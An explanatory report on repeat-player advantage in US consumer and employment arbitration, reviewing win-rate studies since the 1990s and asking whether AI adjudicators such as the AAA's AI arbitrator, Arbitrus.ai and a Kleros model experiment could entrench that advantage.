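# Repeat-player advantage when a few institutions train and run AI decision systems

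## Repeat players, one-shot parties and the AI systems now deciding disputes

A repeat player is a party that appears in many similar disputes and expects to appear in more, such as an insurer, a credit-card lender or a large employer. A one-shot party appears in such a dispute once or very rarely, such as a customer contesting a charge or a worker suing over a dismissal. Repeat players tend to win more often, both in court and in private arbitration, and this difference is called the repeat-player advantage.

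Some of a repeat player's advantage may be deserved. A lender that brings only well-documented claims over unpaid debts would win nearly all of them before a perfectly fair judge. The unearned advantage is the part that the merits of the cases do not explain. A company with an average case can gain it by having an excellent lawyer, so the term does not imply corruption.

Most research on repeat-player advantage concerns human decision-makers. Since 2025 a few organisations have offered AI adjudicators, which decide a dispute or draft a decision for a person to sign. One system can take on cases that would otherwise go to hundreds of different arbitrators, so any bias in it would affect all of those cases.

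### Galanter's typology

The American law professor Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players from one-shot parties in his 1974 essay *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead*. He asked why litigation so rarely redistributed anything from the strong to the weak, even where the rules favoured the weak, and he looked for the answer in the parties rather than the rules.

The first advantage on his list is information. A repeat player has been through the dispute before and can prepare for the next one when it writes the contract. An insurer, for example, drafts the policy, designs the claim form and decides which records to keep, while the policyholder learns which records matter after the loss. Repeat players also gain expertise from handling many cases. A company with five hundred similar cases can keep specialists on staff and spread their cost, while a one-shot party pays for a lawyer to learn the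 subject from scratch. Repeat players also build working relations with the clerks, officials and others who run the institution, and they acquire a reputation as bargainers. Their threats to fight are credible because others know they will be back.

Repeat players can also spread their risk across many cases. Suppose 200 workers each hold a claim for $100,000 against the same employer, each with an even chance of success. If every case went to a decision, the employer would expect to pay about $10 million, and the total would probably land within a million or so of that. Each worker would get either $100,000 or nothing. A worker with rent to pay may well accept $35,000 now. If all of them do, the employer pays $7 million, which is $3 million less than it would expect to pay if the cases were decided, even though no one has decided a case unfairly.

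The last advantage is that a repeat player can give up one case to gain a better rule. It settles disputes that look likely to set an unfavorable precedent and pursues those that look likely to set a favorable one. A one-shot party cares about the money in its own case and has no reason to refuse a generous offer for the sake of future claimants.

Galanter distinguished repeat players from the rich. A homeless man whom the police arrest every month is regularly in court but gains nothing from it. A lawyer who represents injured workers all year gives each one-shot client some of a repeat player's experience, but cannot properly sacrifice one client to win a better rule for the next. Galanter's essay was theoretical, as the word "speculations" in its subtitle indicates, and researchers measured win rates later.

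The list is useful for thinking about AI because only one of its advantages, relations with institutions, involves the decision-maker's sympathies. Repeat players would keep the others even before a perfectly neutral judge, human or AI.

### How consumer and employment arbitration works

In the United States, arbitration usually begins with a non-negotiated clause in the standard terms of a bank, phone company or employer. The customer or worker who signs gives up the right to sue in an ordinary court, and often the right to join a class action. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes such clauses as enforceable as other contracts, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court upheld a clause that ruled out class proceedings. Under clauses like this, claims that might have been combined are brought separately, each by a different one-shot party.

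The clause normally names an arbitration provider, an organisation that administers private disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is the largest in the country. A provider supplies the procedural rules, keeps a roster of arbitrators, collects the fees and handles the paperwork. Since the company writes the clause, the company chooses the provider. (Consumers have sued the AAA for allegedly monopolising consumer arbitration, a suit it has asked a federal court to dismiss, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.)

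Once someone files a claim, the parties need an arbitrator, usually a practising lawyer or a retired judge who earns a fee for each case. Arbitration providers commonly either appoint someone directly or send both sides a list, from which each side strikes names and ranks the rest. The parties exchange less evidence than they would in court. The arbitrator reads the documents, holds a hearing if the rules require one or the parties request one, and issues an award, the binding decision that ends the case. A winning party can ask a court to confirm the award and then enforce it like a judgment.

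Losing parties have very little recourse. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set an award aside for corruption or fraud, for evident partiality, for serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not a ground, and the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot add grounds by contract. "Evident partiality" is also hard to prove. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that an appearance of possible bias is not enough, and that a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator favoured one side. A slight bias across a thousand cases, undetectable in any one of them, would almost never meet that standard.

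Courts are only beginning to consider awards that AI helped to write. A Canadian court set one aside for overreliance on AI, apparently the first decision of its kind. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone would detect such reliance in an award with no glaring errors.

Arbitration changes how much each advantage on Galanter's list matters. Awards bind only the parties and mostly stay private, so a repeat player has fewer chances to win rules that would help it in later cases. But it gets to write the clause that picks the forum, and the arbitrators may hope for another appointment.

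### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. The first version handled construction disputes between two parties who were willing to have the case decided on documents alone. The AAA's earlier announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), described a system trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined with expert-labelled examples, and equipped with a library of structured legal prompts.

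QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build the AAA's system. According to McKinsey, lawyers and dispute specialists from the AAA annotated more than a thousand earlier construction cases, marking the arguments, evidence and decisions. Engineers then worked with arbitrators to learn how they break a claim into parts and weigh evidence, and wrote that knowledge into prompts and "agents", programs that each handle one task in the sequence. "Trained" could therefore mean that engineers adjusted the numerical weights inside a model, or that they gave an existing model instructions and worked examples. Neither account makes clear which the AAA did with the 1,500 awards, and the difference affects how deeply the habits of past arbitrators are embedded in the system.

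The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes how a case proceeds. Both sides upload position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties may comment. They see nothing more until the award is issued. The system summarises and analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits the summaries and gives feedback on the analyses. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed, signs and issues.

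The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so a losing party cannot tell whether the arbitrator overruled the AI, edited its wording or signed the draft unchanged. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching and correcting any errors. How often reviewers in that position change an AI's draft is an empirical question. The product page names seventeen arbitrators on the panel for these cases.

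Both parties must agree to participate, either after the dispute arises or, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), in advance. Advance agreement is harmless between two construction firms with lawyers, but in a standard-form contract it would be another clause that the repeat player wrote and the one-shot party did not read.

The scope has widened less than the early publicity suggested. The 2025 announcement promised further industries, dispute types and larger claims during 2026, without naming any. In the spring of 2026 the law firm Dechert still described the next types as unspecified. By early December 2026 the service covered two-party, documents-only commercial and construction cases. The stated scope does not include insurance claims or payer-provider disputes, in which hospitals and doctors fight health insurers over bills. Adding either would bring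 in some of the economy's heaviest repeat players. The AAA's tool also does not yet decide consumer or employment cases, which are the focus of most worries about repeat players. It does reach some likely one-shot parties, since smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the AAA's commercial and construction caseload, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*.

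Evidence on performance is thin. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. In October 2025, before the launch, it attributed nearly the same figures to early testing on its question-and-answer page. Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of March 2026, the system had not produced any awards, partly because both sides have to consent. Nobody could have measured by then whether its decisions favored either side.

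In slides for a February 2026 talk, the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), its technology chief Diana Didia explained that the organisation tests its AI system against completed cases and uses "human parity", rather than theoretical perfection, as the benchmark. This is a sensible way to catch a system that misreads contracts but a poor way to catch an unearned advantage, because if past arbitrators favoured repeat players, a system that favours them to the same degree will score as accurate.

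### Two contrasts: Arbitrus.ai and Kleros

Arbitrus.ai, from the start-up Fortuna Arbitration, goes much further in removing people. LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) reported a launch date of 3 February 2025 and a promised price one-tenth of the usual cost. Its makers, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, set out the design in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), which reads more like a sales pitch than a law review article. They call the product "Corporate America's dream and Asimov's nightmare" and predict that private automated judging will gradually displace the courts.

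The procedure resembles ordinary arbitration but moves faster. Each side gets seven days for its brief, the parties exchange evidence, the system puts written questions to both of them, and a ruling follows within three days. Unusually, the system decides the outcome before it writes its reasons. Several classifiers, which are statistical models that sort cases into categories, first vote on the outcome: for the claimant, for the respondent, a partial win, or dismissal. Each vote counts in proportion to that classifier's accuracy. A language model then receives the winning result, looks up similar precedents and writes an opinion to explain the result. The stated reasons are therefore not the causes of the decision. If the classifiers had learned to favor insurers, the opinion would still contain a competent legal argument and show no trace of that preference.

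Fortuna's staff review the sum awarded, any ruling that would end a case early, and the first few arbitrations for each new client. Gandall and colleagues expect to phase out these human checks once the system has proved reliable, and eventually the limited human appeal too. They also say Fortuna can train its models to suit a client's preferences. In their mild example, insurers might prefer opinions that cite the policy's wording over a common-law rule. But the source of law an opinion starts from can affect who wins, and the insurers in this example are repeat players.

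The paper asserts that Arbitrus.ai already performs as well as human arbitrators, but its experiment does not test that. The team used AI to generate 100 short disputes with briefs for both sides, ran them through the system and checked the opinions for invented facts or authorities, unanswered questions, and citations that did not support the ruling. They found two such citations and no instances of the other two problems. Those are good results on drafting, but the team left the comparison with human arbitrators deciding the same disputes to future studies. The advertised price cut, from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, also depends on the case, since the paper's own worked example puts the arbitrator's fee in a dispute under $75,000 at about $10,500. In Law360's interview *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders spoke of winning over litigants once the system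 "issues a bunch of rulings", which suggests that it had issued few.

Kleros offers a different kind of contrast because people still make its decisions. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customer disputes to this online platform, where a randomly drawn panel of paid members of the public decides them. Lemon is a party to every one of these disputes, which include an unauthorised withdrawal, a failed transfer and a charge of about $60 on a card that the owner had not used for years.

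Members of the Kleros team gave 99 of these disputes to AI models with the same instructions that the human jurors had received. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, reports that consumers won 3 cases with ChatGPT 5.5 as the juror and 14 with Claude Opus 4.7, which was closer to the human result. When the team replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, eleven outcomes changed, ten of them in the company's favour. The newer model applied the customers' burden of proof more strictly. One company's disputes cannot establish which model was right, and the team has a commercial interest in juries. But the experiment shows that a choice of software, made before any dispute arises, can move results in one direction.

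### Building, adapting and operating

Creating and running an AI system that decides cases involves three jobs, which different institutions may do. The first is building a general-purpose model from vast amounts of text. The second is adapting it to disputes, with past awards, labelled examples, instructions or additional models. The third is operating the finished system, which means accepting cases, setting the fees, deciding when to update and keeping the records. The operator is the institution that runs an AI adjudicator, whether or not it built the underlying model. The AAA, for example, operates a system that runs on OpenAI models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of reporting by The Verge.

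| System | Builds the model | Adapts it | Operates it | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI arbitrator | OpenAI | AAA and QuantumBlack, with past awards, labelled examples and prompts | AAA | An arbitrator revises and signs every award |
| Arbitrus.ai | OpenAI, Meta and others | Fortuna, with its own classifiers and case database | Fortuna | Staff review some rulings, fewer as confidence grows |
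| Kleros experiment | OpenAI or Anthropic | Kleros staff, with written instructions only | Kleros staff, as a trial | None, though human jurors handled the real disputes |

Bias can enter at any of these points, and each requires a different remedy. Past awards that favoured repeat players would bias the model during adaptation, when the operator can choose other examples. The shift between the two versions of Claude came from the builder, which had no part in Lemon's disputes. An operator that depends on large companies for its caseload has a motive to favour them, even if the model is unbiased.

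Concentration can also differ between arbitration providers and the models they use. Ten competing providers could all use one company's model, and a flaw in that model would affect all ten. Or a single provider could use several models and still be the only place where a consumer is allowed to bring a claim.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to entrench repeat players comes down to four premises:

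1. Repeat players hold an unearned advantage before human arbitrators.
2. The causes of that advantage carry over to AI adjudicators.
3. AI adjudicators keep the advantage at its present size or enlarge it.
4. Concentration in a few operators removes the checks that now hold it down.

Each premise can be false independently. The first is false if companies win more often only because they have better cases or settle the weak ones before a decision. Researchers have measured large gaps in win rates, but either merit or advantage could produce such a gap. If the premise is false, AI systems have no existing advantage to reproduce, although they could still create one.

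Repeat players gain their advantage through different mechanisms. An arbitrator who hopes for the next appointment has a personal reason to keep a frequent customer happy. Software earns no fee and so lacks this incentive, but the institution that sells the service may have it. A company's skill in drafting contracts and keeping records should help it with any decision-maker that reads documents. That skill may help even more in a documents-only procedure, where a one-shot party has no chance to be a convincing witness.

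Even if every cause of the repeat-player advantage carries over, the third premise may be wrong about its size. Cheaper proceedings could let one-shot parties bring claims they now abandon, and AI assistance could help them write a passable version of the brief that only the company could afford before. But the AAA already offers a Resolution Simulator, announced in March, that lets a single party obtain a trial decision produced by the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A party with five hundred disputes can use it to learn how the system behaves, beyond what a single dispute would show.

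The fourth premise concerns correction. Claimants can now strike an arbitrator's name from a list, arbitrators disagree with one another, and those with bad reputations can lose work. These checks are weak, and a single system that decides everything would remove most of them. But a single system also leaves a uniform record of its decisions, and its operator could fix a fault everywhere at once, which no provider can do with a roster of several hundred independent lawyers. Whether concentration makes matters worse therefore depends heavily on who may inspect that record and whether anyone can compel the operator to act on what they find.

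## How often repeat players win in arbitration

In most of the American datasets that researchers have examined since the 1990s, consumers and employees win less often against companies that arbitrate frequently than against companies that arbitrate once. The gap ranges from 55 percentage points in the earliest study to zero in a few later groups of cases.

Most of the evidence comes from records that California law requires arbitration providers to publish about their consumer, employment and medical cases. The records include basic facts such as the company, the arbitrator, the amount claimed and the amount awarded, but they omit the arbitrator's reasons and contain little about the legal basis of the claim. Researchers can therefore measure the overall repeat-player advantage, but they cannot check whether the right party won, so they have to infer how much of the advantage is unearned.

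The disclosures also leave out ordinary disputes between businesses, so nobody can use them to find out whether repeat players did unusually well in the construction awards that the AAA used to train its AI arbitrator.

### The early employment studies

Lisa Blomgren Amsler, then publishing as Lisa Bingham, made the first count in *Employment Arbitration* (1997), which examined 270 AAA awards from 1993 and 1994. She treated an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once in the sample, and an employee as a winner if the arbitrator awarded at least $1. Employees won 71% of their cases against one-shot employers and 16% against repeat players. Winning employees recovered 48% of what they claimed in cases against one-shot employers and 11% in cases against repeat players.

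These numbers probably overstate the effect of being a repeat player. The sample included both executives who had negotiated their own contracts and workers whose rights came from a personnel handbook, and many of the claims against repeat players relied on a handbook. *On Repeat Players, Adhesive Contracts, and the Use of Statistics* (Bingham, 1998), a follow-up with 203 awards, found that employees with negotiated contracts won 69% of the time, while those relying on a handbook won 21%. In the same study, employees' win rates differed by about as much between cases against one-shot employers (67%) and cases against repeat players (23%).

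Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, avoided this problem by studying only cases that arose under employer-written procedures. His data covered all 3,945 such cases that the AAA opened and closed between 2003 and 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award. He counted any award of damages, however small, as a win for the employee, a definition he chose because it favoured arbitration. Even so, employees won only 21.4% of the time. Employees in federal discrimination trials had won about 36%, though Colvin warns that different kinds of cases may reach the two forums.

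Employees won 31.6% of cases against one-shot employers and 16.9% against repeat players. The average award, with losses counted as zero, was $40,546 in the first group and $16,134 in the second. Colvin's one-shot group probably included some employers that had arbitrated before 2003 or with another provider. If so, the true gap between newcomers and experienced employers was somewhat wider than he measured.

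### Odds and percentage points

Colvin then used a regression to estimate the effect of each of four factors while holding the others constant: whether the employer was a repeat player, whether the case was a repeat pairing, whether the employee had a lawyer, and the year. The odds of an employee win were about 49% lower against a repeat employer, and a further 40% lower in a repeat pairing.

Many readers will take "49% lower odds" to mean that employees won about half as often. It does not mean that. Odds compare wins with losses, whereas a win rate compares wins with all cases. The conversion takes three steps:

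1. Employees won 31.6% of cases against one-shot employers, so they had 31.6 wins for every 68.4 losses. The odds were 31.6 / 68.4, or 0.46.
2. Reducing those odds by 49% gives about 0.236.
3. Odds of 0.236 correspond to a win rate of 0.236 / 1.236, or about 19%.

The win rate has fallen from 31.6% to 19%, a drop of about two-fifths. If the case is also a repeat pairing, the same arithmetic gives a win rate of about 12%.

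The difference between odds and probability matters more when win rates are high. Two of the later studies describe a reduction in the odds of winning as if it were an equal reduction in the probability, which makes the effects sound larger than they are.

### How frequent is frequent?

A yes-or-no variable for repeat players puts an employer with two cases in the same category as one with two hundred. Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, used a running count of each employer's cases instead. They analysed 2,802 AAA awards from an 11-year period and found that each additional case an employer had in the database lowered the odds of an employee win by 0.3%. This effect compounds, so an employee suing an employer with 100 more cases would have about 26% lower odds of winning, other things being equal.

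This approach assumes that the hundredth case helps an employer as much as the second. David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher, law professors at the University of California, Davis, dropped that assumption in *After the Revolution* (2015). They studied 4,839 consumer cases filed with the AAA between July 2009 and December 2013. Consumers won at least $1 in 35% of the 1,407 cases that ended in an award. Their raw win rate was 42% against one-shot businesses and 31% against repeat players.

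When Horton and Chandrasekher copied Colvin's regression, which used a yes-or-no variable for facing a repeat player, the effect was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for it. They then sorted the businesses into five tiers by how often each appeared and found a very large effect in the top two. *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016) repeated the analysis on 1,082 awards in employment disputes and again found the effect only among the employers that appeared most often.

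The table converts their odds into approximate win rates, starting from the raw rates against one-shot companies. It uses the same numbers of appearances as the consumer study.

| Company's tier | Appearances | Consumer win rate | Employee win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 42% | 23% |
| Low | 2–11 | 41% (not significant) | 19% (not significant) |
| Middle | 12–127 | 40% (not significant) | 20% (not significant) |
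| High | 128–276 | 13% | 11% |
| Super | More than 276 | 4% | 11% |

So a study that only compares companies that have arbitrated before with those that haven't can miss the effect, or attribute it to many companies that have no advantage. On these figures, a business that arbitrated ten times a year gained little advantage over consumers from its experience, but consumers with claims against the heaviest users of arbitration had very poor prospects.

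The top two tiers in the consumer study contained only six companies: AT&T, AT&T Mobility, American Express Centurion, Discover Bank, Sallie Mae and Citibank. Four of the six are lenders. The consumer regression did not control for the type of dispute, so anything unusual about disputes with lenders would look like an effect of frequent arbitration.

Counting appearances is also an imperfect way to measure experience. Horton and Chandrasekher gave each company one score for the whole period, so Macy's, which appeared 200 times, counted as equally experienced in May 2010 and May 2013. A company can also rise through the tiers just because others file many cases against it. In October 2012, a single law firm filed 1,094 cases against AT&T Mobility on the same day, but it is unclear whether the company gained a thousand cases' worth of practice from them.

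The consumer win rate against the six companies fell from 14% in 2010 and 17% in 2011 to 9% in 2012 and 3% in 2013. Horton and Chandrasekher suggest that the companies may have been getting better at arbitration. A change in the kind of claims brought against them would produce the same pattern.

In employment cases, Horton and Chandrasekher found that employees who faced the heaviest users of arbitration won less often, but they found no effect on the size of awards. The definition of a win made little difference to the overall win rate, which rose from 18% to 20% when they also counted employees whom the arbitrator named as the prevailing party but who received no money.

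### Beyond the AAA

Nearly all of this work relied on cases from the AAA, which may be unrepresentative. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) covered 40,775 cases filed between 2010 and 2016 with four providers: the AAA, its rival JAMS, ADR Services, and the system that handles malpractice claims against the health care company Kaiser.

They added cases that companies had filed against individuals, such as debt collection claims. Because a consumer who defeats a debt claim wins without being awarded any money, they determined the winner first by whom the arbitrator had named as the prevailing party, and used the money awarded only as a fallback. They also added controls for the type of dispute and who filed it in the AAA cases, and switched to a regression model whose results are directly in percentage points.

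Controlling for the type of dispute was worthwhile because consumers win relief less often when they contest debts. Chandrasekher and Horton cite a 2015 study in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, examined AAA cases about financial services. Arbitrators gave relief to 7 of 66 consumers who contested a debt (11%) and to 25 of 92 who brought other complaints (27%).

Even with these controls, consumers at the AAA were 23.4 percentage points less likely to win against a high-tier company than against a one-shot business. The raw win rate against one-shot businesses was 48%, so a drop of that size would leave about one consumer in four winning. This is the best evidence that debt disputes do not fully explain the earlier consumer result. The figure is also much less extreme than the earlier one, although the two are not directly comparable because the samples and definitions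 of a win differ.

In AAA employment cases, the reduction was 9.6 points for the high tier and 14.9 for the super tier. The yes-or-no comparison would have been misleading here, because employees won 24% of cases against one-shot employers and 21% against repeat players, a difference that chance could explain.

Results from the other providers are less consistent. In injury and other tort claims at ADR Services, facing a company in the high tier reduced the claimant's probability of winning by 26.7 percentage points. The equivalent reduction at JAMS was 46.2 points, but that estimate is based on 107 awards, only nine of them against one-shot defendants. The regressions showed no significant effect of this kind in JAMS consumer or employment cases. Kaiser's arbitrations can't be used to compare repeat and one-shot defendants because Kaiser is always the defendant.

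The next table gives the raw win rates of the individuals in each study that reported them.

| Study | Cases | Awards | Against one-shot companies | Against repeat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | AAA employment, 1993–94 | 270 | 71% | 16% |
| Bingham | AAA employment, 1993–95 | 203 | 67% | 23% |
| Colvin | AAA employment, 2003–07 | 1,213 | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | AAA consumer, 2009–13 | 1,407 | 42% | 31% |
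| Horton and Chandrasekher | AAA employment, 2009–13 | 1,082 | 22.5% | 16.1% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton | AAA consumer, 2010–16 | 4,570 | 48% | 25% |
| Same study | AAA employment | 1,659 | 24% | 21% |
| Same study | JAMS consumer | 289 | 36% | 19% |
| Same study | JAMS employment | 310 | 29% | 32% |
| Same study | JAMS tort | 107 | 67% | 20% |
| Same study | ADR Services tort | 535 | 74% | 63% |
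| Same study | ADR Services employment | 174 | 57% | 60% |

In AAA employment cases, the raw gap between employees' win rates against one-shot employers and against repeat players is smaller in each successive study, falling from 55 points to 3. The gap narrowed mostly because employees used to do well against one-shot employers and no longer do. Their win rate against repeat players has stayed between 16% and 23% throughout. Part of the narrowing probably reflects the removal of negotiated contracts from the later samples.

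In the AAA employment cases, how often the company arbitrated, the lawyer's experience, the industry, the type of hearing and everything else in the regression together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who won. The regression for consumer cases accounted for 23%. It mattered a lot who filed those cases, as consumers were 37 percentage points more likely to win cases they had brought themselves than cases a company had brought. The unexplained variation includes the strength of the claims, which the public records do not measure.

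### Repeat pairings

An arbitrator who has already decided one of a company's cases might hope to be appointed to the next. If that hope influences decisions, companies should do especially well when they appear before the same arbitrator again, and the early studies found that they did. Bingham reported that employees won 5 of 20 such cases (25%), compared with 86 of 155 other cases (55%). But 20 cases is a very small sample, and if five more had gone the employees' way, their win rate would have been 50%.

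Colvin had far more data. Employees won 12.0% of repeat pairings and 23.4% of other cases. Since only repeat employers can have repeat pairings, he also compared cases among those employers alone, and the figures were 12.0% and 18.6%. Employees without a lawyer in a repeat pairing had the lowest win rate, 8.0%. Colvin and Gough later estimated that each further meeting between an employer and an arbitrator lowered the employee's odds of winning by 6.2%.

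Horton and Chandrasekher think arbitrators' apparent favouritism toward companies they have seen before is a statistical illusion. A company with hundreds of cases is likely to meet some arbitrators twice, so repeat pairings contain an unusually high share of the heaviest users. In their consumer data, the six heaviest users accounted for 23% of the awards but 64% of the repeat pairings. When the regression recorded only whether a company was a repeat player, a repeat pairing appeared to cut the odds of a consumer win by 41%. That effect vanished once the regression grouped companies by how heavily they used arbitration.

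Their employment study found no effect of repeat pairings even in the raw figures, where employees won 19% of repeat pairings and 17% of other cases. In the 2019 data, Chandrasekher and Horton found that the effect had reversed in AAA employment cases, where an employee was 8.2 points *more* likely to win when the employer had already appeared before the arbitrator. They found no significant effect in AAA consumer cases, JAMS cases or ADR Services tort cases.

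The later evidence is stronger because it better separates the effect of familiarity from that of case volume, though it does not quite settle the matter. Colvin and Gough also controlled for the number of cases each employer had and still found an effect. But they adjusted by the same amount for each case, which cannot capture an advantage that begins only after about a hundred cases.

Arbitrators could favour large employers even if there were no pairing effect. Colvin points out that an arbitrator who wants work from a large employer has a reason to rule for it in their first case together, so he counted first cases as repeat pairings if the two met again later. The 2019 study counted only the later cases. If arbitrators favoured large employers from the start, comparing later cases with first ones would not reveal it.

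This kind of comparison may disappear with AI adjudicators. If one system heard all of a provider's cases, every case after a company's first would be a repeat pairing, and researchers would have almost nothing to compare them with. They would also lose the natural variation between arbitrators. *Anything but Arbitrary*, Social Science Space's summary of Colvin and Gough's study, reports that female arbitrators and experienced labour arbitrators ruled for employees less often than others did.

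### Repeat plaintiffs' firms and people without a lawyer

Like companies, some law firms are repeat players. They bring case after case for employees or patients, and their clients win more often than people who have no lawyer or hire a firm that appears only once. In AAA employment cases, Chandrasekher and Horton found that employees won 10% of the time without a lawyer, 21% with a firm that appeared only once, and 30% with a firm that appeared repeatedly. In JAMS employment cases, the figures were 10%, 23% and 43%. At Kaiser, fewer than 1% of the 459 patients without a lawyer won, compared with 14% of those who hired a firm that appeared only once and 36% of those who hired one that appeared repeatedly.

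An employee's lawyer can matter as much as the opponent. In the AAA employment regression, hiring a middle-tier law firm raised an employee's probability of winning by 16.1 percentage points compared with having no lawyer, while facing a super-tier employer lowered it by 14.9 points. An employee with an experienced lawyer and a very experienced opponent would therefore have about the same chance of winning as an employee with neither.

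Selection surely explains some of this. Lawyers who are paid out of the winnings will turn away weak claims, and people with weak claims will then represent themselves or give up. At Kaiser, 377 of the 459 unrepresented patients lost at summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before a full hearing. Many of them may have had no good claim, but others may have had one and not known that a malpractice case almost always needs an expert witness.

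Consumer cases at the AAA are an exception. Consumers won 29% of the time without a lawyer, 47% with a one-shot firm and 28% with a repeat-player firm. In their earlier study, Horton and Chandrasekher found that consumers represented by the lawyers who appeared most often did far worse than consumers with no lawyer. All seventy-six of these cases involved one firm, which allegedly filed boilerplate claims to harass lenders. Those filings would also have inflated the lenders' raw win rates.

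The AAA's AI arbitrator decides cases on documents alone, and existing studies disagree about whether one-shot parties do worse without a hearing. In the 2016 employment study, the sample for the main regression originally included ninety-two documents-only cases, and the employee lost all of them. Those losses are hard to interpret because people with weak or small claims may be more likely to choose the cheaper procedure. The 2015 consumer study found no significant difference between documents-only cases and full hearings, and the 2019 regressions found no significant effect of the documents-only format for AAA consumers or employees.

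### Studies that found little or no gap

The main contrary evidence is a 2009 report by the Searle Civil Justice Institute at Northwestern University, which Chandrasekher and Horton summarise. The report covered 301 AAA awards from 2007, including 240 in cases brought by consumers. Consumers won some relief in 53% of those 240 cases. They won 55% of cases against companies that appeared only once and 52% against companies that appeared more than once, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

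The Searle researchers also tried defining repeat players as companies that had told the AAA where to send new claims, which implied that they had arbitrated there before. Consumers won 43% of cases against these companies and 56% against the rest. The researchers attributed this gap to the companies settling the stronger claims against them, and concluded that it was not evidence of bias.

This is a fair reminder that a gap in win rates may be deserved, but it is weak evidence that there is no gap. A sample of only 240 awards could easily have missed a true difference of ten points. It was also too small to isolate the handful of very heavy users, the group in which the later consumer studies found the effect.

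A 2005 study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported a similar overall result. Consumers won 53 of 97 awards (55%) in cases filed against lenders at another provider, the National Arbitral Forum. The American Bankers Association paid for the study, which is a reason for some caution. A more basic limitation is that an overall win rate does not compare repeat players with other parties.

Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who defends employment arbitration, objected that the early studies on the other side did not control for the size of the employer. The later studies do not either, because the public records do not include it. A company that arbitrates often is usually large, with more money for lawyers and perhaps better personnel policies, and the regressions cannot fully separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of experience in arbitration.

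### When both sides are repeat players

Since 2022, the federal No Surprises Act has sent many surprise-billing disputes between health insurers and out-of-network doctors or hospitals to arbitration. Each side proposes a price for the treatment, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Repeat-player advantage is harder to identify in these disputes because insurers and the large medical groups that bring many of the claims are both repeat players. The medical side has won a large majority of the decided disputes, according to government figures.

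Experience alone cannot explain a result like that, because both sides are experienced. Something else must explain it, such as the rules arbitrators follow when comparing the offers, which disputes the medical groups choose to bring, or how much effort each side puts into its submissions. A repeat player's lopsided win rate in consumer arbitration could have similar causes.

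## Why repeat players win: resources, experience or the cases that reach a decision

There are four main explanations for why claimants win less often against repeat players. A company may have more money, better lawyers and better records than its opponents. It may have learned how arbitration works by doing it often. Arbitrators may favour it because it can send them more work. Or it may settle the claims it expects to lose, so that arbitrators mostly decide the ones it expects to win.

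A company can benefit from resources, experience, case selection and an arbitrator's favour all at once, but each should produce a somewhat different pattern. Only favour involves fault by the arbitrator, and case selection could produce a wide gap in win rates without any unearned advantage.

| Explanation | Pattern in arbitration | Would courts show it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | A full advantage from the company's first case, with little change afterwards | Yes |
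| Experience in the forum | An advantage that grows as the company handles more cases | Yes, for companies that litigate often |
| Favour from arbitrators | An advantage wherever the arbitrator hopes for more work from the company | Probably not, as judges do not rely on litigants for work |
| Case selection | Few wins for claimants in decided cases, but settlements for many of those with strong claims | Yes, for companies that settle in the same way |

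Experience may matter more in arbitration than in court. Awards are mostly private, so a company that has arbitrated two hundred times knows things about arbitrators' habits that a newcomer can't look up. Procedure is also looser, and a newcomer can't learn from a rulebook what arbitrators will tolerate.

Favour is the most serious accusation, and the mixed evidence on repeat pairings neither establishes it nor rules it out.

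### Experience or identity

The companies that arbitrate most are usually large, so comparing frequent users with infrequent ones doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of resources. A researcher has to follow the same company over time to do that.

Suppose consumers win 45% of their cases against one-shot companies. Against one large lender, they win 20% of the first fifty cases and 20% of the next fifty, so that lender had its whole advantage from the start. Another lender seems to have learned from its early cases, because consumers win 45% of the first fifty against it but only 20% of the next fifty.

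Chandrasekher and Horton, in *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, applied this idea to 4,570 AAA consumer awards. They used a count that rises by one each time a company appears, and a separate control for each company to absorb anything that stays the same throughout the period, such as its industry. The count then measures whether consumers did worse as the same company gained experience.

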